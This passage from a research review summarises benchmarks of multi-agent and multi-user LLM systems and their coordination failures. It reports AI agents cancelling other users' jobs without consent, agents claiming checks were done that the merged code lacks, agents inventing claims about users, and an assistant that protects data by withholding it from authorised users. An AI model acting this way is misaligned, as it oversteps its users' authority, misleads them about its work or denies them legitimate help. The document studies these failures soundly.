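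These findings are stronger evidence against deployed agents meeting crowds of strangers than against their working in crowded environments. A developer running five copies of Codex on one project has no rival users to deal with, but the copies can still make incompatible changes. The 19.8% conflict rate comes from pairs of this kind, in which the same product wrote both changes. A single lead agent doesn't remove the problem unless it divides the work so that its helpers' changes don't depend on each other.

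Projects may have become more crowded since researchers collected these samples, because agents now open more pull requests. In Xu and colleagues' data, about 53% of pull requests overlapped in projects with fewer than six agent pull requests, compared with roughly 90% in the busiest projects. But if the numbers of pull requests and projects both quadrupled, each project would be no more crowded than before.

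Premise 2 is therefore well supported for coding agents, whose crowds are usually copies of one product working for a few people. The evidence is weaker for office agents, whose encounters these studies did not count, and for web agents, which are a tiny part of the traffic around them. Driverless cars clearly satisfy the premise because they share the streets with other people.

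## How teams with a shared goal perform as they grow

Premise 3 is that crowding changes how agents perform. Teams with a shared goal are a good first test of this, because a drop in performance can't be due to conflicting loyalties, as it can in MAMUBench, Paliskara and colleagues' benchmark for agents with different users.

### Splitting information among agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 30 kinds of problem with exact answers. A program generates an input, such as a list of numbers, and splits it equally among k agents. Each agent sees only its own part, so the agents have to communicate to find the answer for the whole input. They all run on the same model, and nobody appoints a leader. In each of up to 100 rounds, every agent reads its messages and acts, and anything it sends arrives in the next round.

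The tasks have three levels, which differ in how much communication the best method needs:

- *Aggregation.* Each agent can process its own part and send a short result to one agent, which combines them. To find the largest number in a list, for example, each agent sends the largest in its part. This takes about k messages.
- *Mesh.* Each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours. To compute a running total, an agent has to know the sum of everything before its own part, and the agents can pass these sums down the line. This also takes about k messages, but each depends on the one before.
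- *Global shuffle.* Any agent may need data from any other. Sorting is an example, since a number in the last agent's part may belong at the start of the list. The number of messages grows somewhere between k log k and k².

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the agents communicated through direct messages to one agent at a time, broadcasts to everyone, or shared files they could read and write. No channel was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40.4% of the time with broadcasts and 31.5% with shared files, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did best with direct messages, succeeding 20.3% of the time.

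A low score could just mean that the problem is hard, so the researchers also gave the whole input to a single agent. If SR(1) is the single agent's success rate and SR(k) is the success rate with k agents on the same problem, the *relative coordination cost* is 1 − SR(k)/SR(1). For example, if one agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team succeeds 40%, this is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the team succeeds half as often as the single agent. A value of 0 means the team does as well as the single agent, 1 means it never succeeds, and a negative value means it does better.

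The results for GPT-OSS-120B are below. Each cell gives the success rate of one agent, then of the team, then the relative coordination cost.

| Agents | Aggregation | Mesh | Global shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82%, 0.15 | 90%, 62%, 0.31 | 80%, 41%, 0.49 |
| 10 | 77%, 51%, 0.33 | 73%, 22%, 0.70 | 60%, 9%, 0.85 |
| 50 | 33%, 18%, 0.46 | 30%, 6%, 0.80 | 27%, 0%, 1.00 |
| 100 | 20%, 10%, 0.50 | 13%, 5%, 0.62 | 10%, 0%, 1.00 |

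Even two agents lose 15% to 49% of the single agent's success. With 50 agents, the loss is 80% on mesh tasks and 100% on global shuffles, but only 46% on aggregation.

The single agent also does worse further down the table. Each agent's part stays the same size, so a bigger team means a bigger input. On aggregation tasks, the team's success rate fell from 82% to 10% between 2 and 100 agents, but the single agent's fell from 97% to 20%. The larger input explains most of the team's drop, and a tester who looked only at the team's scores would greatly overstate how much coordination hurts performance. The bottom rows are also noisy. The single agent's scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 runs for each. If so, a score of 13% is only four successes, and the apparent improvement on mesh tasks from 50 to 100 agents is probably chance.

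The small amount of data favours the single agent in this comparison. Parts average only about 300 tokens, so even 100 of them would usually fit in one model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. The best reason to split data among agents is that it doesn't fit in one context window, and these results provide little evidence about that case.

Agents in larger teams sent more messages, but the number of messages grew far more slowly than the number of possible recipients. With DeepSeek-V3.1, each agent in a team of two sent an average of 2.8 messages to its partner. In a team of 100, each agent sent about 14 messages in total, or 0.14 per possible recipient, so most pairs never communicated directly. One agent submitted an answer after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. Submitting too early was the most common failure, occurring in 37% of the runs that the researchers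 classified. In 30%, the agents gave conflicting answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data it needed but calculated wrongly. Some runs failed in more than one way.

An informal leader didn't reliably help. On global shuffles, no run succeeded when one agent became a hub, receiving far more messages than the rest, while a third of the runs without a hub succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the data overwhelmed the hub, though hubs may also have been more common in large teams, which usually failed anyway.

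### Splitting a program between agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ordinary division of labour than splitting up a list that one agent could read by itself. Two coding agents add different features to the same program. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The two features are always compatible, but they usually involve the same code. In one task, one agent has to make images editable and the other has to add backups, and both need to change the code that saves images.

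Each agent works on its own copy of the project. It can message its partner but can't see the partner's changes. When both finish, the tester merges their work and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. As a control, a single agent implements both features.

Across five models, the average success rate was about 30% lower when two agents worked together than when one agent did all the work. The drop was larger for the better models. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent. The drop was smaller for the two smallest models, but they rarely succeeded even alone.

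Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly increase success. Agents that exchanged a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others, because they could agree on who would edit which lines. But agents could avoid conflicts and still fail. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should pass to each other.

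Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find the causes, and sorted them into three groups:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent receives its partner's plan, then writes code as if the partner's changes won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it done, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
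| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no reply |

With 50 runs, these percentages are rough. The separate copies also make the first two problems worse, because neither agent can check the other's claims. Developers on a real project can usually read a colleague's unfinished work.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known earlier list of causes. MAST groups 14 types of failure into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. All three causes in CooperBench are forms of misalignment between agents, and the early submissions in Silo-Bench are partly a failure to check. MAST's percentages are now mainly of historical interest because Cemri and colleagues built it from the work of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

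Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 of the tasks. The success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, some decline is inevitable, because every feature has to work. If features succeed or fail independently, the two-agent result implies a success rate of about 82.8% per feature, which would give 56.8% for three agents and 47.1% for four. The actual rates are lower, so the difficulty of coordinating more agents probably reduced success further, though 46 tasks are too few to measure this effect precisely.

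*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), which presents a system called STORM, offers the explanation that splitting a job of fixed size among more agents makes each piece smaller, but more of the pieces then touch the same files and depend on the same design decisions. In an example from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), eight agents were working on a simulation library under a manager, which assigned several of them different functions in the same file, and their edits overlapped.

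Larger teams don't necessarily finish sooner either. To prevent collisions, STORM has agents resolve each conflict as it arises. In a test on 16 projects, raising the maximum team size from two to eight increased the cost from $199 to $429, but the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

### Large gains and large losses

The tasks in Silo-Bench and CooperBench are awkward to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, one of six benchmarks and one of five ways to organise the work. The five were a single agent, a team whose members worked separately, a team with a lead agent, a team whose members debated, and a hybrid with both a lead and some messages between members. Every configuration had the same tools and the same total number of steps.

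The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
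| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, so the question of whether teams of agents help has no general answer. The relative coordination cost, as defined in Silo-Bench, ranged from −0.81 to 0.70.

The main difference between Finance Agent and PlanCraft is that only Finance Agent's work divides into separate pieces. To assess a merger, one agent can read news about regulators, another can read company filings and a third can study the effect on operations. None has to wait for the others, and a lead agent combines what they find. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall, in that order. When a lead agent divided this among three agents, only the third did anything useful.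 The first looked up a recipe that a search returns instantly, and the second checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by at most 11%. The threshold is imprecise because it is the ratio of two estimates, and the data are compatible with one of them being zero. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent's success rate was well below the threshold, yet teams with a lead agent did 19.2% worse.

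The number of tools seems less important. Workbench has the most tools, with 16, and its results changed little in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, however, inefficient coordination does more harm when agents have many tools to choose from.

Teams of up to four agents had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member got only a fraction of them. This makes the comparison fair, but it only shows how best to use a fixed number of steps. A company that adds agents usually also pays for the extra work, so it could see larger gains or smaller losses.

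### When accuracy peaks at a few agents

Four agents are too few to show whether early gains continue as a team grows. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested every team size from one to eight agents in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents took turns discussing an exam question for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and then the first agent gave the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy tended to peak at a few agents and then fall. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, performance only got worse as the team grew.

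Text length alone does not seem to explain the decline. Language models often make poor use of long texts, and over three rounds two agents write six contributions while eight agents write 24. To test whether this caused the decline, the researchers added neutral filler so that the total length was the same for every team size. On abstract algebra, the model Qwen2.5-72B still rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight.

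This result is weak evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. The researchers used 17 questions per subject and asked each three times, so the percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, a decline of only four answers after the peak. Filler is also easier to ignore than another agent's mistaken argument, so the test can't separate the difficulty of working together from the difficulty of finding the good arguments in a long, relevant discussion.

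The effect of adding agents also varied by subject. In a second test, with a different discussion system and the model Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on algebra questions peaked at 75% with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six. Accuracy on philosophy questions fell from 94% with two agents to 87% with eight. The models answered these exam questions without tools, so the results are better evidence about group discussion than about agents' work.

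Similar agents could also stop adding anything useful well before they do harm. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many of a team's N agents contribute independent evidence. The number can be small because the agents' errors may be correlated, as they can be in trials run on a shared machine. If the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.2, ten agents provide as much evidence as about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred provide as much as about 4.8, and no number of agents can provide more than five would. This explains why accuracy would level off, but a fall requires another cause, such as agents talking each other out of correct answers.

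### Swarms of up to 80 agents

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents planned on a shared forum and submitted their code as pull requests to a shared repository. Anthropic tested five models and recorded the share of pull requests the agents had merged by the end.

It also measured *code sharing*, the share of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote. A file counts for more if the agent wrote more of it. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the remaining 10% and 90%. The agent's code sharing is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A score of zero means the agent worked only on files that nobody else touched.

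The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, swarms of Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and swarms of Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. The agents avoided depending on each other's work instead of learning to coordinate it. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing.

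These measures track how smoothly the agents worked together, but not the quality of what they made. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. Anthropic also tried assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive, and neither made much difference. This is some evidence that a formal structure alone doesn't make a swarm organised.

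Swarms looked much better in the search for security flaws, where agents don't depend on each other's work. The swarm of 45 agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found nearly thirteen times as many flaws in total, but only about three times as many per million tokens (9.9 compared with 3.2).

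Anthropic told the independent agents to look in each project's core code, while the swarm could look anywhere and found about half its flaws outside the core. The swarm found roughly 4.9 flaws in the core code per million tokens, and on that basis Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The swarm could still be somewhat better, since that rate includes tokens it spent searching outside the core.

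The swarm's freedom to choose where to look could account for much of its success. To find out whether cooperation helped, Anthropic would need a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum. The freedom to choose also left gaps, and the swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

### Better models and better organisation

The change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 suggests that newer models may work better in teams, but a stronger model doesn't always lose less from teamwork. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, includes results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent completed 26 of them and two peers completed 13, so the relative coordination cost was 0.5, the same as for the earlier models. Two peers using Relic completed 28. The gain over two peers without Relic is too large to dismiss, though the small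 lead over one agent could easily be chance. A better way of working together removed the loss without changing the model or the number of agents.

*CoCoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents with simulated bodies can plan tasks together, found a smaller decline. The average success rate was 48.8% with two agents, 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while a small open-weight model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Agents that could send messages generally did better than agents that couldn't, but not as well as a single planner with access to all the agents' information.

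Agents sometimes fail only because they can't be sure they have all chosen the same plan. If each agent picks the common plan with probability p, independently of the others, all N do so with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.9, that is 81% for two agents but only 59% for five. Similarly, *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that every standard method got worse as teams grew from two agents to five on DivvyBench, where agents have to settle on a way to divide things up. Success stayed nearly perfect when each agent worked out the division from a shared description of the scene, because they all reached the same answer.

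Software engineering managers have known for decades that teams with more programmers spend more time coordinating. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) recommends organising agents like a surgical team, with specialised roles, few lines of communication and one agent that combines the results.

Commercial coding products already have some of this structure, since a lead agent hands out work to subagents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this arrangement by having agents build whole programs from a description, with the final tests hidden. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. The main tests used three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models, and a smaller test with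 Claude Opus 5.5 had similar results.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but often for reasons that had little to do with teamwork. One task was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy available for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and with subagents it passed 77%. But a single agent passed 75% when given a short instruction to try out the working copy thoroughly before writing any code, so most of the gain on this task seems to have come from extra checking. GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more without being told to, passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

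Lyu and colleagues found two other possible advantages of subagents. The first is that a subagent starts with an empty conversation, while a single agent that works for many hours can get stuck making small edits to the same code. Restarting a single agent with an empty conversation also led to faster early progress. The second is that programs built with subagents had more files and shorter functions, which helped on some tasks but caused failures when the parts depended closely on one another.

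### Which tasks gain from more agents

More agents help most when the work divides into mostly independent pieces and the results are easy to combine or check, as in financial research and searching for security flaws. Teams tend to do worse than one agent when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, or when every piece depends on all the others, as in a distributed sort. Building a large program falls between these extremes. A lead agent that divides the work well can produce a slightly better program than one agent would, at several times the price, but peers who edit the same code without seeing each other's changes can do far worse than one agent.

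How tightly the agents' work is coupled matters more than how many agents there are. In Silo-Bench, a hundred agents working on aggregation tasks had a success rate 50% lower than a single agent's, and just two agents working on global shuffles had one 49% lower.

For teams with a shared goal, premise 3 is well supported, although the change can be an improvement. The size of the loss with the latest models is less certain, because most of the heaviest losses come from models released in 2025, and the most recent experiments mainly test subagents, which have a lead agent to divide their work. The CooperBench results with and without Relic show that the same model can lose half its success or none of it, depending on how the team works. A relative coordination cost therefore measures a model, a task and a form of organisation together, so a developer can't report one number for the model alone.

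## Agents that serve different people at once

A team with a shared goal can fail because its members' work doesn't fit together. When each agent serves a different person, there is a further difficulty, which is that the people want different things and can't all have them. Paliskara and colleagues studied this situation in *Worse Together*. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8-max in 77 scenarios of four kinds:

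- In 25 scenarios, researchers' agents share an overnight token budget.
- In 3, developers' agents share the machines that test code changes before a release.
- In 24, patients' agents share a clinic's calendar.
- In 25, personal assistants place a single order or booking for a group.

The 74 scenarios that don't involve code releases form the benchmark MAMUBench. A current model can handle each request on its own, so failures should mostly reflect trouble with coordination. Only the two Claude models ran on the code-release scenarios, and the group orders have no results for Qwen3.8-max.

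### Why compare teams with a coordinator

Going from one agent with one user to sixteen agents with sixteen users changes both the number of agents and the number of users. Testing a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, separates the two effects. The coordinator faces the same requests and the same shortage as the team, so any difference between their results comes mainly from dividing the users among several agents. In the solo run of the token-budget example, one researcher owns all 92 jobs, so comparing that run with the coordinator's shows the effect of having several users.

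The coordinator has an advantage because it reads every request in one place. An agent in a team starts with only its own user's request and has to ask about the others. The comparison measures this handicap, but a coordinator isn't always a realistic alternative, because patients or rival companies may refuse to tell one agent everything.

Peer-to-peer teams did worse than coordinators in all four environments. The table shows averages for the two models that ran in all of them.

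| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best plan | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
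| Group orders | Orders that honour one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

When the coordinator is the single agent, the relative coordination cost is 0.50 to 0.63 for token budgets and group orders, but only 0.12 to 0.16 for code releases and the clinic.

### Agents that never act

In the token-budget scenarios, agents never see the values used for scoring, so they have to judge which jobs matter most from what the researchers say about them. For example, one researcher's results go into an executive review on Monday, while another researcher doesn't mind waiting until Friday.

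Every job starts automatically, so doing nothing wastes tokens. In the scenario with 92 jobs, the jobs together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody stops any, they use up the budget of 100 million tokens in a little over five hours, when most are only about a third done. Only finished work counts, so somebody has to stop the less important jobs early.

In large teams, most agents never acted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted at least once in teams of 4, but only 25% did in teams of 16. With Sonnet 5, the share dropped from 66% to 10%, so the average number of active agents also fell, from about 2.6 to 1.6. Silent teams did worst, reaching 7% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

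Larger teams also scored lower. A statistical analysis links this to low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. But each team size had its own scenarios (ten with 4 users, eight with 8 and seven with 16), so part of the decline could be because the larger teams had harder scenarios. The comparison between teams and coordinators doesn't have this problem, since both ran the same scenarios. The coordinator scored higher in all 22 scenarios with usable Opus 5 results, and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios for each of the other models.

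Some models raised the group's score by overruling other users. The cluster's software lets any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without agreement or notice an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did. Within a scenario, episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than those without, so a tester who reports only the group outcome may reward behaviour that users would object to. The takeover counts are less certain than the scores, which come directly from the logs, because Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had consented and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

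The researchers improved these teams by adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that decides how to divide the budget. Teams with a lead outperformed leaderless teams by 13 to 57 percentage points at every team size, whether only the lead could change jobs or it could only give advice. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they use, teams beat the coordinator in the scenarios with 4 and 8 users.

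However, that comparison is uneven because the lead and the coordinator had different instructions. Every lead was told to favour the jobs that offered the most benefit per token, even if some users got much less than others. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", and it might have done just as well as the lead if given the same instructions. The researchers also had to discard many episodes because of provider errors, including more than half the episodes for eight of the ten versions of the lead in the tests with Sonnet 5 and four users.

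### Four changes and one test machine

The code-release scenarios show that adding a lead can make things worse. Four developers each want a fix merged before a deadline, but their agents share one or two test machines. In the hardest scenario, testing all four changes takes 130 minutes on a single machine and only 105 are available, so the best plan drops the least important change.

Teams usually did not work in order of importance. For pairs of merged changes, the coordinator merged the more important one first at least 97% of the time, while teams did so 19% to 49% of the time. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead with no further guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5.

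Agents did much better when they knew which changes mattered most. In one version, the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead immediately dropped the change ranked last. These teams averaged 97% with both models, ahead of the coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order but had no lead. These results come from only five episodes per scenario, and the coordinator never saw the manager's order.

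### Urgent patients in a full clinic

The clinic scenarios have 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. The calendar is full, so an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone's routine appointment. It succeeds only if it also finds the displaced patient a new time.

Each scenario has two versions. In one, the patient gives all the urgent facts in a single call, and in the other, the facts arrive over two to five calls. In one example of the second version, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls at 8:00 to move next week's blood test. At 9:16 his daughter calls about her own inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic last night. The antibiotic can interact with warfarin, so he needs the test today, but the agent that learns about the antibiotic is working for his daughter.

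| Model | One call, coordinator | One call, team | Scattered, coordinator | Scattered, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattered facts hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's teams the most. They were 4 points behind the coordinator when each patient explained everything in one call, but about 36 points behind when the facts arrived separately. Opus 5's gap was similar in both versions, so missing information was probably not its main problem. For 80% of the patients Opus 5's teams failed in the scattered version, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the episode. The agents often booked a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Sonnet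 5's teams had an agent with all the facts for only 47% of the patients they failed, so poor information sharing mattered more for them.

The choice of scenarios may exaggerate the gap. During development, the researchers screened for scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. This screening makes it likely that a single agent can do the task, but it also favours scenarios that suit coordinators.

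Messaging didn't reliably help. For four of the five models, silent teams did at least as well as teams that could send messages. Opus 5 had a success rate of 81.0% in silence, compared with 69.5% in the same episodes with messaging. The silent agents could still share facts through notes on a patient's record and the shared calendar. Sending a message also ends an agent's turn in this environment, which may delay bookings, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse in silence, but its silent agents often stopped replying and the test software shut them out, so its result is weak evidence that messages help.

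With three extra instructions, the agents went from doing worse than their coordinators to doing better. The instructions told them to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering an alternative, act on what they heard about other agents' patients, and finish a booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% for their coordinators, which again didn't have these instructions.

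### Messages that arrive too late

Each group-order scenario tests whether the final order or booking meets one user's special request. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food delivery with a limit of $92. One has coeliac disease and asks the others not to spend the budget on certified gluten-free meals for him, because two gluten-free side dishes are enough. An order that follows his request and feeds everyone costs $91.90.

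Agents usually passed on the request, but it often arrived too late. An agent receives new messages only after its current turn ends, so it can place the order while messages are waiting. Across the four models, the request had been sent to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of the episodes that ended in an order, but it was in that agent's context (the text its model was working from) in only 47% to 67%.

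The final order honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the request was in context and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't. Late messages can't explain the whole gap with the Claude coordinators, which achieved 75% and 88%, because even the rates with the request in context are lower than that.

Agents also undid each other's choices. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, at least one edit went against the special request, for example by adding an item the user had declined. One Sonnet 5 team made 519 such edits in a single episode. Claude Opus 5, the judge, also judged that more than half of the Claude teams' episodes contained a made-up claim about a user. The researchers didn't validate these judgements against people's or establish that either behaviour caused the low scores.

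To look for a fix, the researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed. Because results vary by chance, some reruns succeeded without any change, honouring the request 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the ordering agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. The rates reached 78.9% and 72.0% when the software also let agents attach notes to items and required each user's agent to approve that user's part of the order.

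Written rules worked less well than rules enforced by software. In new episodes, agents had house rules against changing another user's items without permission and against ordering before everyone had chosen something. The success rate rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but remained well below the coordinators' rates. Over 90% of the harmful edits to other users' items still came before any message from the affected user's agent.

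### How far the repairs go

Teams with extra instructions beat the coordinator in at least some scenarios in three of the four environments, so the gap is not an inevitable result of giving each user a separate agent. But these results don't show that teams are better than coordinators, because the coordinators never had equivalent instructions. The researchers also tested the extra instructions on scenarios where they had already seen the failures, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

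No single repair worked everywhere. A lead greatly improved the use of token budgets, but it made no difference to group orders and did harm in the hardest code-release scenario. All the repairs also require someone to control the agents or the software they share. Agents from different companies may have no common lead or rules, and their users may be in open conflict, whereas the users in these scenarios can usually compromise.

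This is good evidence for premise 3, that crowding changes performance. Under the default arrangement, models that could handle each request individually scored up to about 60% lower than the coordinator. As with teams with a shared goal, how much performance drops depends heavily on how people organise the agents.

### Scheduling with private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five agents a private calendar, whereas the clinic's agents could all see the same one. Each calendar has 16 slots, and errands fill 60% to 100% of them at the start. The agents have to schedule five meetings, one after another, each involving three of the five users. A meeting counts only if all three agents put it in the same slot, and they may have to move errands to make room. Because the calendars are private, each agent has to reveal something about its user's day to reach an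 agreement.

The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings when every errand was equally inconvenient to move, and between 77% and 84% when some were more inconvenient than others. A simple program called IMAP scheduled every meeting. Each participant sends the organiser a number for how inconvenient each slot is, and the organiser picks the slot with the lowest total. This reveals a great deal about everyone's calendar. Two programs that reveal almost nothing scheduled only 46% to 63% of meetings. IMAP had an advantage over the language models, which were instructed not to share this information in detail. Its perfect record still shows that the scheduling itself is easy once the organiser has the necessary information.

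An agent that keeps its user's costs private can make the result less fair. When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its users' calendars, but it had the highest unnecessary costs and divided the burden least evenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little basis for a fair choice. Privacy doesn't always have this effect. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and divided the burden most evenly.

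Sending more messages didn't reliably produce better schedules either. With equal costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages per meeting but didn't have the lowest unnecessary cost. Zou and colleagues tested only groups of five and didn't run a coordinator that could see every calendar, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty comes from crowding.

### One assistant with several users

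An assistant in a company chat channel is also a kind of coordinator, but its users talk to it directly, and some may try to mislead it. Yang and colleagues, whose meeting-scheduling results appeared earlier, tested 26 models on conflicting instructions and privacy as well. They describe the assistant's problem as choosing an action a, among those that the rules allow, to maximise

Σ wᵢUᵢ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how much the action benefits user i and wᵢ is the weight given to that user. Their tests fix the weights and rules in advance. They therefore measure whether a model follows a stated policy, and not whether it can work out a fair compromise.

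In the test of conflicting instructions, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks for more work on it. The model receives each user's level of authority and instructions to favour the higher-ranking user. The best models are good at choosing which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9.

Models carried out requests less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. A control experiment raises doubts about whether the conflict itself caused the errors. Four models received only the highest-ranking user's request, which should have raised their accuracy if conflict was the cause. Accuracy rose for two weaker models, GPT-4o mini (by 5.8 points) and Qwen3-30B (by 11.0 points), but barely changed for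 GPT-5.2 and fell by 7.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may do worse in the conflict scenarios because the requests themselves are harder, though the control didn't include the newest models.

The privacy test gives clearer evidence that other users matter. The assistant guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Its privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing they shouldn't, and its utility score is the share of authorised users who get the information they ask for. Both scores are necessary because an assistant that refused everyone would have perfect privacy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but only 60.4% for utility. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked more but was more helpful, with 91.1% for privacy and 84.1% for utility. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1% and 92.9%.

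Privacy also tends to weaken as a conversation continues. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth, so a one-question test would have missed most of its leaks.

To find out what the other users contributed, the researchers repeated the episodes with one person talking to the assistant at a time. The effect on privacy differed by model:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less secure in a group. Its privacy score fell by 20.2 points over a conversation with several users, but by only 6.6 points when it was alone with the attacker.
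- GPT-5.2 was more secure in a group. It leaked restricted information in 32% of episodes when alone with the attacker and in none when other users were present.

However, GPT-5.2 was much less helpful in a group. It gave authorised users the right information 60.3% of the time, compared with 99.5% when they were alone with it. All four models in this experiment were more helpful to authorised users one at a time, though the difference was small for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crowding therefore changed both security and helpfulness, and a tester couldn't have assumed it would make every model leak more.

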